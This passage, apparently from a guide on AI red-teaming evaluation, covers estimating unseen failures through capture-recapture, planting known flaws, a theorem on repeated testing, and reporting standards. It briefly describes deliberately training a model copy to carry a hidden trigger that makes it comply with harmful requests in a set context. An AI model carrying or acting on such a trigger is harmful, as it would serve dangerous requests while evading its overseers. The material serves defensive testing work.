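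A consistent attacker can satisfy the rule especially quickly. In Erdem's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three services in 85% of its runs but never used login details from one service to get into another. Repeated runs would soon find the same three vulnerable services and still miss attacks that combine them.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

The evaluator can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose one search finds 60 kinds, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second search found half of the 60 kinds from the first. If it also found half of all other kinds, then its 50 kinds are half of the total, so there are 100 kinds in all. Together the searches have found 80, so 20 remain unseen.

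Ecologists call this capture-recapture. If the searches find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> kinds, and *m* kinds appear in both, the basic estimate and Chapman's correction for small samples are

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} \qquad\qquad \hat N_{\text{Chapman}} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Chapman's version gives 99 here, with a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 115, which would leave between about 4 and 35 kinds unseen. The correction makes more difference when the overlap is small. In an example from Geer's *The Undiscovered* (2015), someone marks 41 frogs, later catches 62, and finds marks on six of those. The basic formula estimates 424 frogs in the pond, and the corrected one estimates 377.

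The method assumes the population stays the same between the two samples. If developers retrain the model after the first search, the second search will have few of the old failures left to recapture. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) describes leaving the flaws one team finds unfixed so that a second team can find them again. The second attacker also shouldn't see the first one's archive, because copying from it would increase the overlap.

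Another assumption is that all kinds of failure are equally easy to find, which is never true. In the following made-up example, two searches work independently, and each has a 90% chance of finding any easy kind and a 10% chance of finding any hard kind. The numbers are averages.

| Kinds of failure | True number | Found by each search | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 40.5 | 50 |
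| Hard | 150 | 15 | 1.5 | 150 |
| All together | 200 | 60 | 42 | 86 |

The searches have found 78 kinds between them, so an estimate of 86 suggests that only eight are missing, when the real number is 122. Both searches find the same easy failures, which makes the overlap larger than it would be if all kinds were equally easy to find. In general, if a kind has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> of appearing in the first search and *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second, the estimate is approximately

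$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\text{average}(p_1) \times \text{average}(p_2)}{\text{average}(p_1 p_2)}$$

This estimate is too low when the kinds of failure that are easy for one attacker to find also tend to be easy for the other. At the extreme, a failure that neither attacker can produce has no effect on the estimate. But if one attacker specialises in single messages and the other in long conversations, their finds will rarely overlap, and the estimate will be too high.

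Analysing the easy and hard kinds separately gives the right answer in the example. Geer reports that researchers at Bell Labs recommended this in 1993 for design reviews, as long as at least two reviewers find some of the same faults in each group. But the estimate for the hard group depends on one or two shared finds. The basic formula gives 225 hard kinds with one shared find and about 113 with two.

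Mistakes in the lists also affect the estimate. If 10 of the second search's 50 failures are false, and none of them is among the 30 shared ones, the estimate should be 60 × 40/30, or 80, instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the general rule for comparing a list with a complete and correct one. Here, the false entries inflate the estimate by a factor of 1/0.8, the reciprocal of the second list's precision.

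*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* tests how badly the method can fail. It estimates how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log, and checks the estimate against a complete record. In one set of simulations with three logs, 95% intervals normally contained the true number about 95% of the time. When the simulated losses fell a fifth more heavily on actions that one of the logs couldn't record, only 19% of the intervals contained it. The intervals were hardly any wider, so the results gave no sign of the problem.

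In a live test, outages hit two logs at the same time. The interval estimated from these two logs alone contained the true number in 10 of 277 usable runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outages didn't affect, raised this to 269. For a red team, the best second search is likewise one that fails for different reasons than the first. A human team could work alongside an automated attacker, for example. Geer suggests at least three independent penetration tests of the same software. With three lists, an evaluator can check whether some pairs of searches overlap more than others, but no comparison can reveal a blind spot that all three share.

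### Planting failures

None of these methods can detect a failure that every search misses, unless someone already knows that it is there. Leverett and colleagues mention that some security teams insert vulnerabilities on purpose to measure how many their testers find. If testers recover *a* of *A* planted flaws and find *r* real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is

$$\hat N = r \times \frac{A}{a}$$

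For example, if a search recovers 16 of 20 planted flaws (80%) and also finds 40 real kinds of failure, the estimated total number of real kinds is 50. With only 20 planted flaws, the 95% interval for the recovery rate is about 58% to 92%, so the total could be from 44 to 68.

A fuzzing study, *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023), planted 141,278 small faults in seven programs, such as a reversed comparison or a changed variable type. AFL++, the best of the four fuzzers tested, ran the faulty code for 30.9% of them but detected only 28.3% of those, or 8.8% of the total.

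Most of the undetected changes didn't cause a crash, so the fuzzer couldn't recognise them. Adding a tool that detects memory errors raised the share of reached faults that the fuzzer found from 28.3% to 34.2%. Some changes have no effect on what the program does, so no test could find them. The recovery rate is therefore more useful for comparing fuzzers than for estimating how many real bugs a fuzzer finds.

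An evaluator can do something similar with a language model by training a copy to fail in a known way, for example by complying with a harmful request only when it arrives in a particular context. The evaluator has to confirm that the training worked, so that the search isn't penalized for missing a flaw that never appears. The red team then searches the copy without knowing what the flaw is. The training may also change other behaviour, so the copy can be used to measure the red team's recovery rate but not to list the original model's failures.

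The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose a search finds 80% of the planted flaws and 40 real kinds of failure. The estimated total is then 50 real kinds, but if the search found only 40% of them, the true total is 100. Görz and colleagues raise a similar concern about test sets built from known bugs, which may contain many that are easy to detect. If developers have already used a fuzzer on the program, the remaining bugs will also be ones that this fuzzer tends to miss. The same applies to models, because before release developers usually remove the failures that their own red team found.

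The number of planted flaws matters too. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find vulnerabilities when a file contains several. In C code, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities when there was one per file but only 39% when there were nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. This may affect a repeated search less than a single reading of a file, but a test with one planted flaw could still overstate how thoroughly the search covers a target with many.

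Planted flaws are most useful when the search misses them, because the misses show that the search has gaps and, if the evaluator chose the flaws well, where those gaps are. A high recovery rate is convincing evidence of a thorough search only if the flaws vary in difficulty and include some that the grid has no cell for. People who did not design the attacker should plant the flaws, since its designers may overlook the same possibilities in both tasks.

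### A guarantee that depends on an unknown number

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing and repair can eventually deal with every attack in a finite set. Their theorem requires four things:

- The set contains a fixed number of attacks, *N*.
- In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of discovery, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
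- Developers repair each discovered failure before the next round.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

If *T* is the number of rounds until no attack works, then

$$P(T > t) \le N(1-\epsilon)^t$$

The proof starts from the chance of missing a single attack, which is at most 1 − ε in one round and therefore at most (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup> over *t* rounds. The chance of missing at least one of the *N* attacks is no more than the sum of these individual chances. The rounds don't have to be independent, so the attacker can change its methods as it learns, as long as the chance of finding each remaining attack never falls below ε.

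To be 95% sure of finding everything, the evaluator needs enough rounds to bring the bound down to 0.05.

| Attacks (*N*) | Lowest chance of discovery per round (ε) | Rounds for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,673 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | About 10 million |

A thousand times as many attacks would require only about 70% more rounds, because the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of attacks, *N*. If the hardest attack were ten times harder to find, the search would need about ten times as many rounds.

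ε is the chance of finding the hardest attack in the set. Nobody knows its value, because that attack may not have been found yet. A long search without discoveries can show that undiscovered failures are rare, but the theorem requires that none of them be too rare. If the attacker can't produce one of the attacks in the set, ε is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of rounds. Majumdar and Chavan note that generating a more diverse set of attacks does not establish the theorem's condition either.

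Using several methods can raise ε. Suppose an automated attacker can't hold conversations, but a human team has a 1% chance per round of finding any given failure that requires a conversation. If the human team works in one round out of 20, chosen at random, the chance of finding such a failure is 0.05% per round. With *N* = 1,000 and every other failure at least as easy to find, 95% assurance would take about 19,800 rounds. Using the human team more often would reduce this number, but replacing human rounds with automated ones would not help find failures that require a conversation.

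Repairs that work against a whole family of attacks also reduce the number of rounds needed. If each round finds one of 1,000 equally likely attacks and developers repair only that one, they need about 7,485 rounds on average to repair them all. If the attacks form 100 families of ten and each repair covers a whole family, developers need about 519 rounds.

The conditions on repair are also hard to verify. *ARES* (2026) reports that the discovery rate in a second round of red teaming fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after a repair, and interprets this as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. The drop is large, but it covers only failures the red-teaming system could discover. The remaining failures were also different, often involving complex reasoning or ambiguous situations.

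The theorem also assumes that the set of attacks doesn't grow. Majumdar and Chavan show that if longer conversations keep adding new attacks, there can always be one that works, even if developers eventually deal with each attack.

### An order for the checks

No single rule in this section covers every reason a search can stall, so an evaluator has to combine them. The order matters because some checks depend on others. For example, capture-recapture is useless if the labels are unreliable, and a second attacker needs the same grid as the first.

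1. Before the search, write down the version of the target model, its system prompt and tools, the permitted length of conversations and the definition of a failure. Choose the descriptors, the stopping rule and its tolerances at the same time, so that nobody can pick a flattering window afterwards.
2. Plant flaws of varying difficulty in a copy of the target model and run the attacker on it. If the attacker misses a whole type of flaw, improve it before spending the main budget.
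3. Run at least three separate searches from different starting prompts and save every attempt. Stop only when all of them meet the stopping rule, and record how far their finds agree.
4. Audit the judge and replay the failures. Correct the labels before calculating anything else.
5. Redraw the discovery curves on finer grids and with descriptors that the searches didn't use.
6. Freeze the attacker and run a fixed batch of new attempts to measure its chance of finding something new.
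7. Run a substantially different attacker, preferably including skilled people, while the original continues with the same number of extra attempts. Use the overlap to estimate how many kinds both have missed, and treat the result as a probable underestimate if the attackers have similar strengths.
8. If any check turns up many new kinds, correct the cause and repeat the affected steps. If none does, report that the search has saturated within the stated scope.

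A small team may not have the resources to do all of this. Steps 4 and 5 take the least extra work because they mostly reuse the existing log, though replaying failures requires some new queries, so they are a good place to start. If the team can run only one more search, using a different attacker will usually be more informative than rerunning the same one, because it can reveal blind spots that repeated runs share.

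### What to disclose

Readers can judge a claim of saturation only if they know how the evaluator reached it. Majumdar and Chavan recommend recording the input and its context, the response, the versions of the system and its defences, and the criterion for calling the response a failure. If a model's responses vary, they also want anyone who claims to have fixed a failure to state an acceptable failure probability and give evidence that the model meets it. A report on a whole search needs more information than this.

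| Item | Details to give |
|---|---|
| Scope | Model version, system prompt, tools, languages, conversation length and types of harm tested |
| Effort | Number of attempts, including those that the attacker refused to make or the judge couldn't score |
| Stopping rule | The rule, its window and tolerances, and whether the evaluator chose them in advance |
| Discovery record | Curves for filled cells and failing cells, with the numbers of kinds seen once and twice |
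| Descriptors | How the program assigns them, how often repeated labels agree, and how the curve looks on other grids |
| Judge | Rates of false alarms and missed failures, with the number of responses that people checked |
| Repeated searches | Number of runs, their starting prompts, and how many kinds each run found alone |
| Frozen attacker | Number of attempts, number of new kinds, and the confidence interval |
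| Different attackers | How they differ, their budgets, their new finds and their overlap with the original |
| Planted flaws | Who planted them, what types they were, and how many the search recovered |
| Checks left out | Which of the checks above the evaluator skipped, and why |
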